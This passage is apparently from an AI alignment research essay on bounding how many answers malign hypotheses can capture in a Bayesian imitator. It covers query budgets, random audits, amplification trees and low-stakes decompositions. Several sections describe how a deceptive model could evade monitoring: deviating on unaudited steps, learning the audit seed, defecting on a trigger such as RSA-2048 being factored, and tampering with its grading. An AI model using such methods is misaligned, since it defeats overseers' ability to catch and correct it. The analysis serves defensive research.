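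None of the half-million models is malign. Each uses fixed probabilities throughout, so evidence against a wrong model builds up whenever its client makes a request. The 487 queries were needed only to resolve ordinary uncertainty about which model is right, so they don't show that prevention takes few queries in practice or that the proofs just need tightening.

### Hypotheses that each err at a different time

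Christiano describes a much harder case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The human is deterministic, and the learner faces N decisions with N hypotheses, one of which is correct. On one decision, which the learner cannot identify in advance, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic answer. On each of the other decisions, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the others and treats the correct answer as the catastrophic one.

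With a thousand hypotheses, the learner first faces a decision on which 999 agree and one disagrees. On the next, 998 agree and one disagrees, and so on. The hypothesis that disagrees is almost always wrong, but in one case it is the true model. The learner can't tell which case that is, so if it must avoid even one catastrophe, it has to query every time, and each query eliminates only one hypothesis. Cohen notes that the decisions aren't quite symmetrical, because wrong hypotheses drop out along the way, but he accepts the conclusion that the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. He adds that the bound he can prove is worse.

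A learner that took a majority vote and was then told the true answer would make only one mistake in the entire series, because that mistake would eliminate every remaining wrong hypothesis. So the choice in this example is between about a thousand queries and one captured answer.

Cohen finds the example preposterous for the early stage of learning, when many crude hypotheses fail. In the same thread, Kosoy replies by treating that stage separately from what follows. Her algorithm is for yes-or-no questions and a deterministic human. It needs a lower limit δ on the true model's weight and an upper limit ε on the total malign weight. It first discards every hypothesis with weight below δ. Then, for each question, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict "yes" and, separately, of those that predict "no". If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if all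 surviving hypotheses agree, it gives the answer with more weight. Otherwise it asks the human.

If "no" has a weight of 0.30, "yes" has 0.10 and ε is 0.05, the algorithm answers "no". Even if every malign hypothesis predicted "no", the honest hypotheses predicting "no" would still weigh at least 0.25, which is more than the 0.10 for "yes", so a learner with no malign hypotheses would have given the same answer.

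Kosoy counts the queries in two parts. While the surviving weight is well above ε, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each one removes about half the weight. That takes about log(1/ε) queries. Once the surviving weight is down to around ε, a query may remove only one hypothesis. Each has a weight of at least δ, so there can be about ε/δ of these queries. The total is roughly

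log(1/ε) + ε/δ

and the second term is R. If ε is 2^−50 and δ is 2^−150, the first part takes about 50 queries and the second may take 2^100. Christiano agrees with the count for deterministic humans. He expects R² for humans whose answers vary, because malign hypotheses can then hide in small shifts of probability.

For the same R, the expected number of captured answers is at most about 69 if we tolerate them. This comparison is the main reason to look for tasks that can still succeed with a few captured answers. However, it is a worst-case comparison. If Cohen is right that R is below one, Kosoy's second term disappears and prevention is practical.

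Tolerance isn't free of human effort either, since the limit of 69 assumes that the engineer reveals her true answer after every step.

Kosoy's algorithm also assumes that honest hypotheses make only harmless mistakes. It prevents malign hypotheses from deciding an answer, but the honest ones can still be wrong. In another comment, she calls a version of this assumption "cheating", because a series of actions can be dangerous even when each comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She would prefer to assume that any dangerous strategy is complicated to describe, even given a full description of the human.

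Christiano raises two further problems. An imitator that compares all plausible hypotheses has to run them all, which could multiply the computation behind each answer by R. And if many such systems are in use, they might all stop and wait for a human at the same moment. Kosoy would address the second problem by starting with a single AI project that would first work out how to organize everything else.

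### Running out of queries

Nobody will ask 2^100 questions, so the designer has to set a budget. Christiano argues that if the budget is a billion queries and there are a billion competent malign hypotheses, the designer should expect an attack at least as bad as the billionth-worst one available. Otherwise, some hypothesis would have passed up a better opportunity than the one it took.

Cohen disagrees because a malign hypothesis has to deviate before the imitator decides whether to query, and with a small enough α, a serious deviation is very likely to trigger a query. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous and save queries for them. To use up the query budget, a billion hypotheses would have to expose themselves to help the next one, and Cohen sees no reason why any of them would. He also prefers to limit the percentage of steps that involve a query,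 which leaves no fixed total to exhaust, so merely delaying attacks counts as a success.

Other commenters doubt that malign hypotheses would be so selfish. One suggests that a malign hypothesis with a poor chance of taking control might prefer that a random other one did. Cohen replies that it would probably value a world shaped by another malign hypothesis almost as little as a world shaped by us. The logarithmic limit on captured answers doesn't depend on these guesses about motives.

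### Precision in a large tree

Amplification adds another requirement. Christiano suggested that in HCH, the imitator's chance of catastrophe can exceed the human's by at most about one part in N, where N is the size of the tree.

He doesn't explain why, but a calculation suggests a reason. Suppose a disaster requires a particular combination of answers across all 1,111,111 calls in the six-level tree described earlier. If the imitator makes each of those answers 1 percent more likely than the human would, the combination becomes 1.01^1,111,111 times as likely, or about 10^4,800. If each answer is only 1/N more likely, where N is the number of calls, the factor is about 2.7.

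Christiano suspects that the number of queries has to grow at least in inverse proportion to the permitted excess. If so, the human would have to answer on the order of a million questions for one tree, about as many as the tree has calls, not counting any queries that R requires. The imitator could apply what it learned to later trees, so the human would not have to repeat this for every task, but amplification is meant to save the human from answering that many questions.

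Cohen doubts that a looser standard than 1/N would be enough. His theorems do not reach 1/N, and he is about 75 percent confident that the problem is in the proofs, not the algorithm. Christiano suggests that predictors that also update on what the human would have done elsewhere in the tree might give a guarantee for the whole tree instead of one call at a time. He says he had not thought about the idea in years, and nobody in the thread develops it.

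### Trading queries for mistakes

A defense can prevent every captured answer, tolerate them, or do something in between. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) studies a learner with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is always right. The learner may say "I don't know", may make up to k mistakes, and is told the true answer after every step.

When k is zero, the learner can answer only if all surviving hypotheses agree. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with H hypotheses says it at most H − 1 times. For some lists of hypotheses, the learner cannot guarantee fewer. In one such list, which has the same structure as Christiano's example, each hypothesis answers "yes" to one question of its own and "no" to all others, so the learner must say "I don't know" to every new question until it finds the "yes".

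A learner that is allowed one mistake can count how many hypotheses are in the minority on each question. If there are at least √H, it says "I don't know", which removes at least √H hypotheses and so can happen at most √H times. If there are fewer, it goes with the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than √H hypotheses are left, and the learner can avoid another mistake by answering only when they all agree. In total, it says "I don't know" at most about 2√H times. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where a second egg makes it possible to skip floors.

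With k mistakes, the limit is (k + 1) · H^(1/(k+1)). For 2^100 hypotheses of equal weight, which corresponds to a prior ratio of about 2^100 if all but one are malign, the formula gives the following limits.

| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" answers (at most, roughly) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^30 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 4 | 5.2 million |
| 9 | 10,240 |
| 19 | 640 |
| 100 | 0, by majority vote |

Nearly all the queries needed to prevent every captured answer go toward preventing the last few. A task that could survive nine captured answers would need at most about ten thousand queries, which a small team could answer in a few weeks. Tolerating even a handful of captures therefore greatly reduces the number of queries, and the task does not need to survive the full number that the prior ratio allows.

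Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, find the best possible deterministic algorithm for any list and any allowance of mistakes. They also show that without realizability, when the true answers may differ from the best hypothesis on up to l questions, there are finite lists for which every algorithm that abstains only finitely often must make at least l mistakes. An imitator whose list lacks the true model may therefore be unable to prevent every wrong answer with any finite number of queries.

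### Learning to avoid catastrophe with a mentor

Recent work on catastrophic errors has moved away from Bayesian weights. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the agent's overall chance of survival. The agent aims to make that product almost as high as the mentor's while asking less and less often, and it never observes the chances.

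Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking the mentor falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, for example, the agent has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Even if wrong guesses carry an average risk of only one in 40,000, the agent has about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding a catastrophe after 450,000 of them.

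The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and that "local generalization" holds: doing what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as good as doing what the mentor would do in this one. The agent mostly follows a standard method that gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor so far, and it asks the mentor at random times to keep those weights up to date. It also asks before taking any action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both go to zero.

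The agent does make mistakes, but the weights keep them few and the similarity check limits the harm each one does. This is close to the reasoning behind low-stakes decomposition, although here the low stakes come from an assumption about similar situations rather than from splitting up a task. Plaut and colleagues also show that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor were fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, which is impossible in general even for fairly simple classes of policy.

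The guarantee can require many more queries when situations have many relevant features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper limit on queries over a million steps is about 100,000 when each situation is described by one number, and about 720,000 when it is described by ten.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change what happens next. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point, so everything an agent loses after trapping itself in a bad situation counts against it. The agent's average loss per step still goes to zero, and so does how often it asks for help. Kosoy proved a related result in 2019, but for a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

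Neither result covers an imitator that has every program on its list. Such a list can fit any pattern of answers, so it is not learnable in the sense these guarantees require, and the negative result applies to it in the worst case. Similarity is also hard to apply to questions in ordinary language. "Is the valve safe to open?" and "Is the valve safe to leave open?" differ by one word but may have opposite answers.

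## The feedback that the limit depends on

The limit of 69 assumes that the engineer reveals her true answer after every step, but if she had time for that, nobody would need the imitator. A malign hypothesis loses no weight for captured answers that she never checks. If she stopped checking altogether, a malign hypothesis that held most of the weight at that point could capture every later answer. The defense therefore depends on how few answers she can check while still keeping captures rare.

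### Random audits

Suppose a random draw after each step decides, with probability q, whether to audit it. Let cₜ be the chance that step t produces a captured answer, given everything that came before. In the derivation for a deterministic human, revealing her answer lowered ln(m + δ) by at least cₜ, where m is the malign weight that still fits the evidence. If she reveals it only with probability q, the average fall is at least q · cₜ. The falls still can't add up to more than ln(1 + R), so

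expected captured answers ≤ ln(1 + R)/q

If 1 percent of a million steps are audited and the prior ratio is 2^100, the engineer answers about 10,000 questions and the limit is about 6,900 captured answers. The table shows other audit rates, assuming five minutes per answer.

| Share of steps audited | Engineer's answers | Full-time work | Limit if R = 2^20 | Limit if R = 2^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
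| 100% | 1,000,000 | 42 years | 14 | 69 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 4 years | 139 | 693 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5 months | 1,386 | 6,931 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 weeks | 13,863 | 69,315 |

For a fixed audit rate, the limit doesn't grow with the number of steps, although the engineer's work does.

When she checks every answer, a malign hypothesis that puts all its probability on its wrong answers captures only one. When she audits 1 percent of answers at random, it captures 100 on average before an audit eliminates it. A hypothesis that puts 99 percent on each wrong answer can capture about 1,500 at that audit rate, compared with 15 under full checking. An attack that needs only ten particular answers has a 90 percent chance of avoiding every audit, and one that needs 69 still has about an even chance. Random audits therefore work well against attacks that need thousands of wrong answers, but poorly when a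 few are enough.

If the human's answers vary, the same reasoning gives the earlier limits with ln(1/δ) replaced by ln(1/δ)/q. When q is 1 percent, the limit on changed answers in a million steps rises from 5,900 to about 59,000, and the limit on answers she would never give rises from 69 to 6,900.

### Choosing when to ask

The audit formula has a close precedent. *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) studies a learner that follows the majority of N experts, one of whom is always right, and sees the true answer only when it asks. If it asks with probability p whenever the remaining experts disagree, it makes at most (log₂ N)/p − log₂ N mistakes in expectation. Helmbold and Panizza subtract log₂ N because they don't count a wrong prediction as a mistake if the learner asked, since it could wait for the true answer before acting. With 2^100 experts and p at 1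 percent, the limit is 9,900 mistakes.

They also show that a learner that asks few questions must make many mistakes. Suppose an adversary divides a million steps into 30,000 groups of about 33. In each group, a different expert says "yes" and everyone else says "no", and the adversary has picked the perfect expert at random. A learner with 10,000 questions has at most one chance in three of asking during the group where the perfect expert says "yes". Otherwise it follows the majority and gets all of the roughly 33 steps in that group wrong, so it makes at least 22 mistakes on average.

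A learner can do better than a fixed rate by asking more often when the experts are evenly split. If only one expert in a thousand disagrees, a single question that proves the minority right eliminates 99.9 percent of the experts, so the learner can ask less often in such cases. With the same 10,000 questions, this rule lowers the limit from 9,900 mistakes to about 1,400. An analysis by Helmbold and Panizza implies that even the best strategy can't guarantee fewer than about 100. They conjecture that the best strategy makes at most twice as many mistakes as their lower bound, which would be about 200 here.

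*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) reports simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 steps. A forecaster that chose when to ask for the true answer did only slightly worse than one that always saw it, and needed far fewer true answers. But the simulations test ordinary learning, not resistance to malign hypotheses.

All the limits above rely on realizability, the assumption that one hypothesis is perfect. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) drops this assumption and compares the learner with the best single option in hindsight. Its learner updates only after a query, and each query reveals the best action before the learner acts. With k queries in T steps and n options, the excess loss is at most on the order of T² ln n/k². Ignoring constants, 100,000 queries in a million steps give a bound of 6,900 when ln n is 69, ten times the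 limit with a perfect hypothesis. With 10,000 queries the bound is 690,000, which is nearly useless.

### Delay and parallel evaluation

The audit formula also assumes that the imitator waits for the engineer's reply to each audit before taking the next step. If b steps run before any update, the weights stay fixed throughout the batch, and a malign hypothesis can capture all b answers before it loses anything. A hypothesis that deviates on every step of a batch escapes all audits with probability (1 − q)^b. Repeating the derivation with a batch in place of a single step gives

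expected captured answers ≤ ln(1 + R) · b / (1 − (1 − q)^b)

For a million steps with R at 2^100 and q at 1 percent, the effect of the batch size is as follows.

| Steps in a batch | Pauses for audits (average) | Limit on captured answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6,900 |
| 10 | 9,600 | 7,200 |
| 100 | 6,300 | 10,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 69,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 693,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | all of them |

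The engineer answers about 10,000 questions in every case. Small batches add little to the limit, because about 100 steps pass between audits anyway. Once a batch is much longer than 100 steps, the limit grows in proportion to its length.

This is a serious problem for amplification, since much of the appeal of a tree is that many calls can run at once. If all 1,111,111 calls in the six-level tree run before any update, and R is 2^100, malign hypotheses may hold nearly all the weight for the whole run. By deviating together, they can control almost every answer, including the one at the top. Audits would then remove them, but too late for anyone who had already acted on the result. Pausing to update after each level barely helps, because the bottom level alone contains a million calls.

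Evaluating the tree one call at a time restores the original limit but is much slower. At one second per call, the computation takes about 13 days. The engineer's 11,111 audits take another 926 hours, or about 23 working weeks, and the imitator has to stop for each one. Batches of 100 calls would cut the computing time to a few hours if each batch ran in parallel, but the audits would take just as long.

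Another option is to run the whole tree in parallel and hold back the result until the audits are done. If any audited answer differs from the engineer's, the operators discard the tree, update the weights and run it again. A tree with 459 captured answers has only a 1 percent chance of passing a 1 percent audit. If the imitator draws one hypothesis for each whole tree, the earlier argument also limits how many trees with at least c captured answers will ever pass:

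expected number released ≤ ln(1 + R) · (1 − q)^c / (1 − (1 − q)^c)

For c = 1,000 this is 0.003, no matter how many trees the imitator runs. For c = 1 it is about 6,900. Holding results back therefore almost rules out the capture of a whole tree, but a single captured answer at the top still gets through 99 percent of the time.

Under this rule, every tree has to wait for 926 hours of the engineer's work, and some have to run again. With one hypothesis per tree, malign hypotheses can force at most 69 discarded runs in expectation, though crude hypotheses could cause more. The rule also assumes that the human is deterministic. If her answers vary, a difference between her answer and the imitator's may only reflect that variation, and discarding a tree for every difference would leave few usable trees.

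### What an audit has to satisfy

A malign hypothesis must not be able to tell which steps the engineer will check. Helmbold and Panizza point out that any fixed rule for asking fails badly against an adversary, who can make the majority wrong exactly when the learner doesn't ask. If the engineer audits only during office hours, for example, a malign hypothesis can deviate at night. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes choosing which answers to check only after the system has given them. If the system can't predict the choice, the cases people check can't differ noticeably from the cases they don't.

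Christiano doubts that researchers would ever really need a cryptographically secure random number generator to schedule audits, but a malign hypothesis makes the requirement stricter. Suppose a computer generates the whole audit schedule from a 64-bit seed. Among 2^64 variants of a malign hypothesis, each with a different seed built in, one has the correct seed. Specifying the seed lowers that variant's prior weight by 64 bits, but if the malign hypotheses started 100 bits ahead of the true model, the variant is still 36 bits ahead. It can then capture every unaudited answer without losing any weight. A seed much longer than the malign hypotheses' lead in bits would prevent this, as would fresh physical randomness at every step.

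The audits also have to continue for as long as the imitator is in use. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that a model with access to text from the internet could work out the date, how closely people are watching it, and whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a number too large to factor with current methods. It could behave well in every test and deviate only when the factors appear. Testing before deployment can't reproduce that moment, but random audits during use can still catch the deviation, because an answer given then is as likely to be checked as any other.

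The engineer also has to answer the same question in the same context as the imitator. If the imitator's answer drew on 400 pages of earlier exchanges and she reads only the last two, her reply tests a different prediction. The same is true if she spends five minutes on an ordinary question but an hour on one she knows is an audit. Amplification helps because the context of a single call can be short enough for her to read. Kosoy warns that an attacker might also exploit the physical difference between a human giving an answer and an AI giving the same answer, which is harder to remove.

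Finally, a captured answer must not be able to change the audit. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes a question-answering system that learns only from episodes in which nobody reads its answer. A human answers the same question, and the system's answer stays in protected storage until a simple program compares the two. If an engineer read the imitator's answer before giving her own, it might persuade her, and her agreement would then count as evidence for the hypothesis that misled her.

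The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects that the comparison still takes place on a physical computer that the system might be able to influence, so relying on it is like relying on a secure box to contain something that is looking for ways to cause harm. Christiano replies that gradient descent wouldn't train a system to tamper with its own grading, and that the danger is part of the general problem of systems acquiring unintended aims. Wei Dai at first thinks that a system whose actual goal was to match the human's answer would remove the worry, but then notices that such a system could also get a match by changing her answer. To be safe, the system would have to act as though it had no influence on her answer, even if it did, and Dai calls such a system "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

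Control over the audit would be especially valuable to a malign hypothesis because it would reverse the update. If a captured answer leads someone to replace the engineer's recorded replies with false ones, the malign hypothesis gains weight for having predicted them and the true model loses weight. Wei Dai describes a related risk, in which a system expects a hostile government or another AI to take over its training signal and begins giving answers that serve the future controller. Christiano's *low stakes alignment* excludes such cases by assuming that AI systems cannot corrupt their training process quickly. A longer delay between an answer and its audit makes that condition harder to meet.

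In a tree, even an honest audit can miss the effects of an earlier capture. When the engineer audits the top call on the water-treatment plant, she sees the same replies about cost and safety that the copy at the top saw. If the reply about safety is false, she may recommend the wrong plan. If she does, her answer matches the imitator's, and the audit correctly finds no capture at the top. Only an audit of the call that supplied the false reply could reveal the earlier capture.

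### Imitators that run faster than people

A human can check only a limited number of answers per day, so a faster imitator lowers the audit rate. If the imitator makes 1,000 calls a second and the engineer needs five minutes per audit, she can check one call in 300,000. If R is 2^100, the limit is about 21 million captured answers.

The limit means that, on average, malign hypotheses can capture no more answers than the imitator produces while the engineer answers 69 questions, which takes her just under six hours. If the imitator runs ten times as fast, it produces ten times as many answers in that time. Running it only while she is available keeps the audit rate from falling further, but she still takes just under six hours to answer 69 questions.

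More auditors would help only if they could stand in for the person the imitator predicts. A colleague may disagree with the imitator only because the colleague would answer differently from that person. A team could avoid this problem by training the imitator to predict what a randomly chosen member would say. Ten people could then check ten times as many answers, but members would sometimes disagree, so the weaker limits for a human whose answers vary would apply.

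### Repeated rounds of retraining

When developers repeat amplification, each new imitator learns to predict the engineer working with the previous one. In the thread on *Formal Solution*, the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi worries that a limit on errors in one round might not be enough, because the model could drift further from the human each time. Cohen agrees that the limits would grow and thinks they should chain together from one round to the next, but he doesn't work out how fast they would grow.

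Kosoy doesn't consider the problem fatal. She argues that the guarantee already covers imitation over an extended period, and that repeated amplification only lengthens the effective period. The designer can compensate by making the imitator more cautious, and the drawback of doing so is bounded.

Her argument works well if the target is always the engineer alone and the learner keeps its weights. More rounds then mean more steps, and a malign hypothesis uses up its lead only once. But if each round trains a new learner on a new target, the malign hypotheses may start each round with their full lead. With a million steps per round and a 1 percent audit rate, ten rounds could allow 69,000 captured answers instead of 6,900.

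Captured answers can also become part of the next target. To audit the second imitator, the developers ask the engineer what she would say after consulting the first. If the first imitator gives her a captured answer and she relies on it, the second learns the resulting mistake as the correct reply. Suppose each answer depends on ten from the previous round and is wrong if any of them is wrong. If captures affect 0.7 percent of answers in each round, up to 0.7 percent are wrong after the first round, 7.6 percent after the second and 77 percent after the third. Auditing the first imitator against the engineer alone could still uncover the original capture, but the developers would then have to retrain every later imitator that had learned from it.

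Realizability also becomes harder to satisfy. Kosoy notes that after enough rounds, the combined system will be too complex for a learner to simulate exactly, even if the human wasn't. She expects to handle this with infra-Bayesianism, her framework for learning when no hypothesis describes the world exactly. Christiano is fairly uncertain that it will work.

Kosoy also raises a problem with amplifying a human by predicting what they would say after thinking for a very long time. A hostile AI could exist by then, or in the imagined scenario that the imitator has to predict, and influence the answer. Consulting many copies of the human in parallel avoids this, but only works for tasks that people can split up. Working in parallel also favors running many calls before the engineer has checked any of them, which is when malign hypotheses can capture the most calls.

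## When a limited number of captured answers is harmless

Suppose the engineer can reveal her answer after every step, so that the expected number of captured answers is at most 69. Whether that is few enough depends on the task. If the imitator is estimating the cost of ten thousand separate repairs, 69 wrong estimates might waste some money. But even one captured answer is too many for a plan that fails unless every answer in it is right.

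Christiano set out this problem in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016). He argues that a learning system can't finish learning before people start to rely on it, because some features of the world never appear in the training data. Researchers can often limit the total number of mistakes but can say little about when the mistakes will happen. Christiano would therefore like to build systems that survive a small number of errors even if an adversary chooses when they occur. The alternatives are to give up supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples with known answers, or to understand it well enough to control its errors. He doesn't want to abandon a method that works so well, and he doubts anyone is close to understanding it that deeply.

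He thinks designers should want this robustness even if they don't expect an adversary. If a few well-chosen errors can break a system, he takes that as a sign that the designers have missed some flaw, such as training data that rarely covers the questions that matter.

One of his own proposals fails the test. In it, a person asks the system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the person asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the first answer if all three are consistent. The person then picks one half at random and repeats the procedure until a single number is left and it is easy to check by hand whether it is prime.

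Suppose the system wrongly treats 1 as prime and gets everything else right. Its answers about ranges are consistent with each other, but its final answer is wrong. The check reaches the number 1 in only one run out of 8,000, so on average the system gives about 8,000 wrong final answers before it receives the feedback that would correct it. Christiano thinks one wrong final answer should have been enough to correct it.

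Splitting the question into thousands of tiny ones did not lower the stakes here, because whether a total is odd or even depends on every item. If the person had instead asked how many primes there are, the same mistake would have changed the answer only from 1,007 to 1,008, and 69 such mistakes could have changed it by at most 69, as long as the additions were right.

### Christiano's definition of low stakes

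In 2021 Christiano precisely defined a low-stakes situation, in which a system can make errors without serious harm. No small set of decisions matters much by itself, and the system only needs to perform well on average over a period much longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain it.

More formally, suppose a system makes T decisions in a row. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system gives output y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. The definition uses two more quantities:

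- ρ is the largest difference that the choice of output at one step can make to Uₜ.
- k is the latency, which means that developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it has to make the decision at step t + k.

The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most on the order of

ρk√T

Suppose one decision can cost at most $1,000 and the system makes a million decisions. If it is retrained after every decision, the permitted loss is about a million dollars, or one dollar per decision (ignoring constants). If retraining lags a hundred decisions behind, the permitted loss rises to $100 per decision. The total permitted loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the loss per decision becomes small if the system runs for long enough. But the guarantee is worthless if ρk, the maximum loss from one decision times the retraining lag, is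 comparable to the value of everything we care about.

Christiano argues that online training can reach this goal if the objective is good. Let yₜ be the system's output at step t and yₜ* the aligned one. Because Uₜ assumes aligned behavior from the next step on, the value of giving yₜ now is the same as the value of giving yₜ₊₁* at the next step:

Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*)

When we add up the losses Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ) over all steps, the intermediate terms therefore cancel, leaving the value of aligned behavior throughout minus the value the system actually achieved. So the total loss is exactly the sum of the losses at individual steps, and a learner that does well on those steps on average also does well overall.

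The learner is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments. It has a proven limit of the required form if the loss function is convex (has a single valley) and the aligned model used for comparison stays fixed. When the questions change, the system may do badly for a while, but developers keep retraining it on the new questions and can tolerate the mistakes in the meantime.

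Christiano offers only an informal argument for neural networks, because their loss functions aren't convex. He also concedes that nobody can compute Uₜ exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that no one will learn for years.

A Bayesian imitator of a deterministic human has a stronger guarantee than Christiano's goal requires, because the guarantee assumes realizability and his definition does not. If no captured answer causes a loss greater than ρ, then 69 of them cause a total loss of at most 69ρ, whether there are ten thousand steps or ten billion. Christiano's goal permits a loss of about 100ρ over ten thousand steps and 100,000ρ over ten billion.

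### Steps that are dangerous only together

Suppose the town releases ten million dollars to a contractor only if two separate calls to the imitator approve the invoice. The invoice is false, and the engineer would refuse it both times. Each step has a stake of zero, because one wrong approval does nothing if the other call correctly refuses, but two captured approvals release the whole sum.

Christiano's ρ includes this danger, but the stake of a step does not. The stake is defined on the assumption that all the other answers are correct, whereas Uₜ takes the past as it happened and assumes correct answers only from the next step on. Once someone has the first false approval, the second is worth ten million dollars, so ρ is also ten million. A designer who estimated ρ by considering one error at a time, with all the other answers correct, would put it far too low.

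The defense needs a condition on sets of steps. Let B be the capture budget and C the amount of harm that counts as a catastrophe. For any set S of steps, let H(S) be the most harm that wrong answers at those steps can do if all the others are correct. A division of the task is a low-stakes decomposition if

H(S) < C for every set S of at most B steps

Assessing the stakes of each step covers only sets with one member. Ten thousand steps form about 50 million pairs and more than 10^177 sets of 69, so nobody can check them one by one. A designer therefore needs a general reason why no set within the budget is dangerous.

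The simplest such reason is that the harms add up. If a wrong answer never does more damage alongside other wrong answers than it would do alone, then

H(S ∪ {i}) ≤ H(S) + H({i})

for any set S and any further step i. By adding one step at a time, we find that the harm from any set is at most the sum of its stakes. This holds if each answer sets the repair budget of a different building and no building's budget affects another's. It also holds if harms overlap. Two wrong answers that each ruin the same pump do no more damage than one.

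Adding up the stakes of individual answers underestimates the harm when a safety margin absorbs the first few errors. If either of two pumps can supply the town, a wrong answer that disables one does no harm, but two wrong answers can disable both and cut off the water. Gradual changes can also add up. If each captured answer raises the dose of a treatment chemical by 2 percent of its normal level, and the water is safe up to twice the normal dose, then every stake is zero, but 69 captured answers raise the dose to 138 percent above normal, which is past the safe limit. Backups and margins are the usual ways to make single errors harmless, so a designer who relies on them has to check combinations of errors with particular care.

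As Kosoy warned in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, individually harmless hypotheses can be dangerous in combination. One crude hypothesis might wrongly approve the invoice at the first call and correctly refuse it at the second, while another does the reverse. Following either one throughout would keep the money safe. But an imitator that follows the first hypothesis at the first call and the other at the second approves the invoice both times and pays the contractor, even though neither hypothesis is malign.

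Ordinary mistakes therefore count towards the dangerous sets, even though they don't count against the limit on captured answers. If an ordinary mistake produces the first approval, a malign hypothesis only has to capture the second. If dangerous strategies are always complicated to describe, as Kosoy would prefer to assume, simple mistakes are unlikely to combine into one by accident.

In one respect, the condition on sets asks for more than is necessary. It treats all sets of 69 steps as equally available to an attacker, but capturing particular answers reliably is expensive. Suppose the payment needs j approvals, one after another, and the engineer reveals her own answer after each. With a lead of 100 bits, the best a malign hypothesis can do is spend 100/j bits on each approval. By the earlier formula for what a deviation costs, the chance that all of them are wrong is then at most

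(1 − 2^(−100/j))^j

This is 99 percent for 10 approvals, 53 percent for 20, about 4 percent for 30 and about one in 2,400 for 40. So 40 approvals may be enough to protect a single payment, even though 40 is well within the budget. These figures hold only if the engineer's answer arrives between approvals. If all 40 calls run at once, a malign hypothesis that holds nearly all the weight can capture them all. A town that makes thousands of payments also gives the hypothesis thousands of chances to succeed.

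### Ten thousand steps and 69 captures

If harms do add up, B captured answers can cause at most the sum of the B largest stakes. That sum depends on how evenly the task spreads its stakes across steps. The table shows four ways to spread them over 10,000 steps, with all figures given as shares of the total harm that would result if every answer were wrong.

| How the stakes are spread | Largest stake | Sum of the 69 largest | Limit on expected loss if R = 2^100 |
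|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.01% | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| 100 steps share half, the rest share the other half | 0.5% | 34.5% | 25% |
| In proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 10.2% | 49.2% | 39.5% |
| One step holds half, the rest share the other half | 50% | 50.3% | 50.3% |

If 10,000 steps have equal stakes, 69 captured answers lose 0.69 percent of the total. If one step holds half the stakes, capturing its answer loses half the total, and the other 68 captured answers together add about a third of a percent. Dividing the remaining half among a million steps instead of 9,999 would not protect the large one.

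The last column takes into account that a malign hypothesis can't capture 69 chosen answers with certainty. When 100 steps share half the total, it does best by giving each of them a wrong answer with probability one half, which uses one bit per step and captures 50 on average. When one step dominates, this limit offers no protection, because the hypothesis can capture that step with 99 percent reliability using less than 7 of its 100 bits.

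These figures assume that the engineer reveals every answer. If audits reveal only 1 percent, the limit rises from 69 captured answers to about 6,900, which is 69 percent of the total when the stakes are equal. Splitting the task into a million equal steps would lower the limit to 0.69 percent, but at the same audit rate she would again have to answer 10,000 questions. With equal stakes, the limit on the expected share lost is 69 divided by the number of answers she gives. A finer split therefore helps only if she also gives more answers or if it removes a step with an unusually large stake.

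The averages in the table are also less useful when the total harm isn't the sum of the harms from each wrong answer. If each wrong answer only loses some money, a designer might accept an expected loss of 0.69 percent and not worry much about an unlucky run that loses 1 percent. But if the 70th wrong answer breaks a dam, the designer has to plan for the unlucky run, so the budget should be 110 captures, a number that a run very rarely exceeds.

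### Which opportunities malign hypotheses would take

Summing the largest stakes means assuming that malign hypotheses find the best opportunities and don't interfere with each other. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano, Cohen and Hubinger disagree about how likely that is. The learner they discuss queries the human when its models' predictions differ, but much of the argument also applies to an imitator that tolerates some captured answers.

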